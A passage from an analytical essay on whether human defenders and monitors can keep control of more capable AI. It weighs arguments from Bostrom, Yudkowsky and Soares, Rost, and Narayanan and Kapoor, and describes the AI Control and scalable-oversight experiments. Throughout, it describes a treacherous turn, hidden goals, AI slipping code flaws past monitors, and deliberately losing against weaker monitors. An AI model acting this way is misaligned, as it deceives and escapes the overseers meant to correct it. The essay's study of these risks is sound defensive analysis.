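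In terms of the formula, Buterin argues that E₁ will rise as well as E₂. If both rise tenfold, the odds don't change. But people have to install air filters before the attack, in every building where they might matter, while the attacker can choose the time and place. In that scenario, the AI also runs much of the government and industry by the time it attacks, so it might have designed the defences. Buterin's proposals would work much better if people had not yet put the AI in charge of so much, and if the assistants came from developers it did not control.

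### Reasons to expect a collapse

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described how one AI project might gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead big enough to dominate the world. In his scenario, an AI that is good at AI research improves itself, and the improved version is better at making further improvements. If this takes days or weeks, rivals have no time to catch up. The AI can then outdo them in other areas, such as inventing weapons, breaking into computers or persuading people. Bostrom adds that a system planning this would have good reason to cooperate while it was weak and turn on its developers only when it was strong enough to succeed. He calls this a treacherous turn.

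Bostrom's argument depends on how fast the leader pulls ahead. Kapoor and Narayanan claim that adversaries, especially states, can match the best AI systems within months, which would usually leave several rivals of similar ability. They also note that AI developers already rely heavily on AI, so they expect its role in research to grow gradually rather than suddenly. With several leading systems, it would be harder for one to dominate. But people might not be safer, because the systems could cooperate, and a lead of a few months could still be enough for one to dominate if m were high.

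Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares base their argument less on speed in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that developers grow AI systems through training rather than designing them piece by piece, so the systems will end up with goals nobody intended. They say a superhuman system with such goals would win a conflict with humanity, and like Robert Miles in his comparison with a grandmaster, they think we can be confident of this without knowing how. The system might well use a method that depends on something people have not discovered. They also say people would have only one attempt at controlling such a system, because nobody would be left to learn from a failure.

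titotal's reply to Miles, that a strong enough handicap can outweigh skill, applies here too. To predict the winner, we also have to know what resources each side has, and how much the better player can do with them. An unknown method would still need materials, equipment and time to test it. Yudkowsky and Soares don't give a way to calculate how large the capability gap would have to be before these needs stopped mattering.

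A weaker version of their argument still holds despite this objection. Defenders have to protect themselves against every method that could work, including those they haven't thought of, while the AI has to find only one. A castle designer in 1300 could not have anticipated heavy siege guns by studying attacks with ladders. This is a good reason not to rely on a list of known threats, but it doesn't show that a workable method would be available to an AI at any particular level of ability.

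Rost gives a more specific account of how control could fail all at once. He applies six tests to an institution: whether the people it governs can assess the reasons for its decisions, whether anyone can hold it to account, whether people can correct it or shut it down, whether they can contest its decisions effectively, whether it stays within its assigned role, and whether the wider system keeps working if it fails. He finds that an imagined superintelligent authority with a limited mandate has deep-seated failures on four of these tests. He thinks better institutional design might fix the last two, such as by having several AI systems check one another.

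Rost is less hopeful about public reasons and effective contestation, which he thinks require new political theory. These two and accountability all depend on overseers who can judge for themselves what the system is doing. In ordinary institutions these checks can fail separately, but he expects all three to deteriorate together once the overseers can no longer follow the system. On this view, the five advantages could look like varied defences until people lost the ability to judge the AI.

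Rost considers the objection that he has built the result into his tests, since he takes them from theories of democracy that already hold that people should understand their rulers. He replies that the same tests give mixed results for real institutions. For example, central banks largely pass the accountability test, while software that helps judges decide prison sentences partly fails the legitimacy test. These results show that the tests can distinguish between institutions, but not that every form of control requires understanding.

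Rost's argument mostly doesn't apply to physical limits that people set in advance, such as a cap on outgoing data. He also distinguishes reasoning that people can't see from reasoning they couldn't follow even if they saw all of it. Better tools for inspecting AI systems might solve the first problem. He suggests handling the second by restricting a system to areas where people can judge the results, as passengers can judge whether a plane lands safely without understanding how it flies.

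### Weaker AI that people can trust

Defenders could narrow the gap by using AI systems that are less capable than the adversary but more trustworthy. Narayanan and Kapoor's methods of control include having simpler, more reliable systems oversee more capable ones. In the contest where the defender has 1,000 times the adversary's resources, a defender with an effectiveness of 1 has a 9 per cent chance of beating an adversary with an effectiveness of 10,000 if m is 1. If AI helpers raise the defender's effectiveness to 10, that chance rises to 50 per cent. If they raise it to 100, the chance rises to 91 per cent, although each helper is still only a hundredth as effective as the adversary.

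A helper's loyalty can matter more than its ability. Suppose a weak model would raise the defender's effectiveness to 20 and has a 99 per cent chance of being loyal, while a strong model would raise it to 100 but has only an 80 per cent chance. Suppose also that a disloyal model always causes defeat. If m is 3, the defender wins 88 per cent of the time with the weak model and 80 per cent with the strong one. If m is 1, it wins 66 per cent with the weak model and 73 per cent with the strong one. In a steeper contest, extra ability stops being useful sooner, so loyalty matters more.

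Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues tested this kind of arrangement in *AI Control* (2023). They had GPT-4 write programs and try to hide flaws in them, and they assumed the older GPT-3.5 was too weak to plot anything itself. GPT-3.5 rated how suspicious each program looked, and people, who had time to check only a few, reviewed the most suspicious ones. In another version, GPT-3.5 rewrote the suspicious programs. Both methods worked considerably better than simple alternatives, though the capability gap was modest and the researchers knew what kind of attack to expect.

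Oversight would be much harder across a wider gap. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), by Joshua Engels and colleagues, treats oversight as a game between players with different Elo ratings. People use a model they trust to oversee a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. For a final system 400 Elo points above the first, the paper estimates that the whole chain would succeed about 52 per cent of the time in a debating game, but only about 10 per cent in a game about hidden flaws in code. The games were simplified and the models are now old, so the large difference between the two tasks is more informative than the figures themselves.

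The contest function probably exaggerates what many weak helpers can do, because it adds up their efforts even though copies of one model share its blind spots. Weak helpers are more useful for work that people can divide up, such as searching millions of records for a known sign of intrusion, or checking whether every entry point to a network is secured. They can also have computing power, time and access to the adversary's records that the adversary lacks, at least while it is still on its developer's computers.

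### What to look for before the gap is large

Narayanan and Kapoor make two testable predictions. They expect that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially in teams with simple tools, at forecasting political events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think human performance at both is already close to the limit that chance allows.

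*AI is Not Normal Technology* describes some of these predictions as already false and others as about to be. The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues are some evidence against the second one, because an AI raised about three times as much extra money for charity as professional canvassers did. But Narayanan and Kapoor had already warned against reading much into such tests, since people often give to charity willingly. They discuss an earlier study in which participants could give up a £20 bonus. It would be much stronger evidence against their prediction if an AI could regularly persuade employees to break a security rule when they knew they might lose their jobs.

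Security teams provide another test. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, skilled people working with AI should continue to do better than AI alone at most real tasks. If security staff start making results worse whenever they overrule the software, as human partners eventually did in chess, people are no longer narrowing the gap themselves. Buterin's view implies that defenders should be able to use AI to find and fix flaws faster than attackers can exploit them, so break-ins at well-protected organisations should become rarer even as the attackers' AI improves.

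Bostrom's account would become more plausible if the top AI project's lead over its rivals grew from months to years, or if each new model made the next one arrive sooner. Rost's account would gain support if independent checks started to miss the same faults, for instance if a company's monitors, its outside auditor and a regulator all approved a system that later turned out to have a serious fault. Yudkowsky and Soares would expect training to keep producing goals that nobody intended, and patches to hide those goals instead of removing them. We would learn less about their view from a long period without serious incidents, because a capable AI waiting for better odds would also cause few incidents.

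A good record alone can't show at what capability gap a defender's advantages would fail. Suppose a defender wins 99.9 per cent of contests against an adversary 100 times as effective. That record fits an m of 3 with a break-even point of 1,000 and an m of 1 with a break-even point of 100,000 equally well. If the adversary then becomes ten times more effective, the defender's chance of winning falls to 50 per cent in the first case but only to 99 per cent in the second.

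Developers could learn which case they were in by testing monitors of different strengths, with the same resources, against the same AI system and counting how often it got past each one. When the gap doubles, the defender's losses should roughly double if m is 1, but rise about eightfold if m is 3. In the example, losses would rise from 1 in 1,000 to about 2 or 8 in 1,000, so the developers would need many thousands of trials to tell the two cases apart. They would also need the AI to try its best. A system that recognised the experiment could lose on purpose against the weaker monitors, which would make the defender's losses seem to grow more slowly with the gap than they really do.
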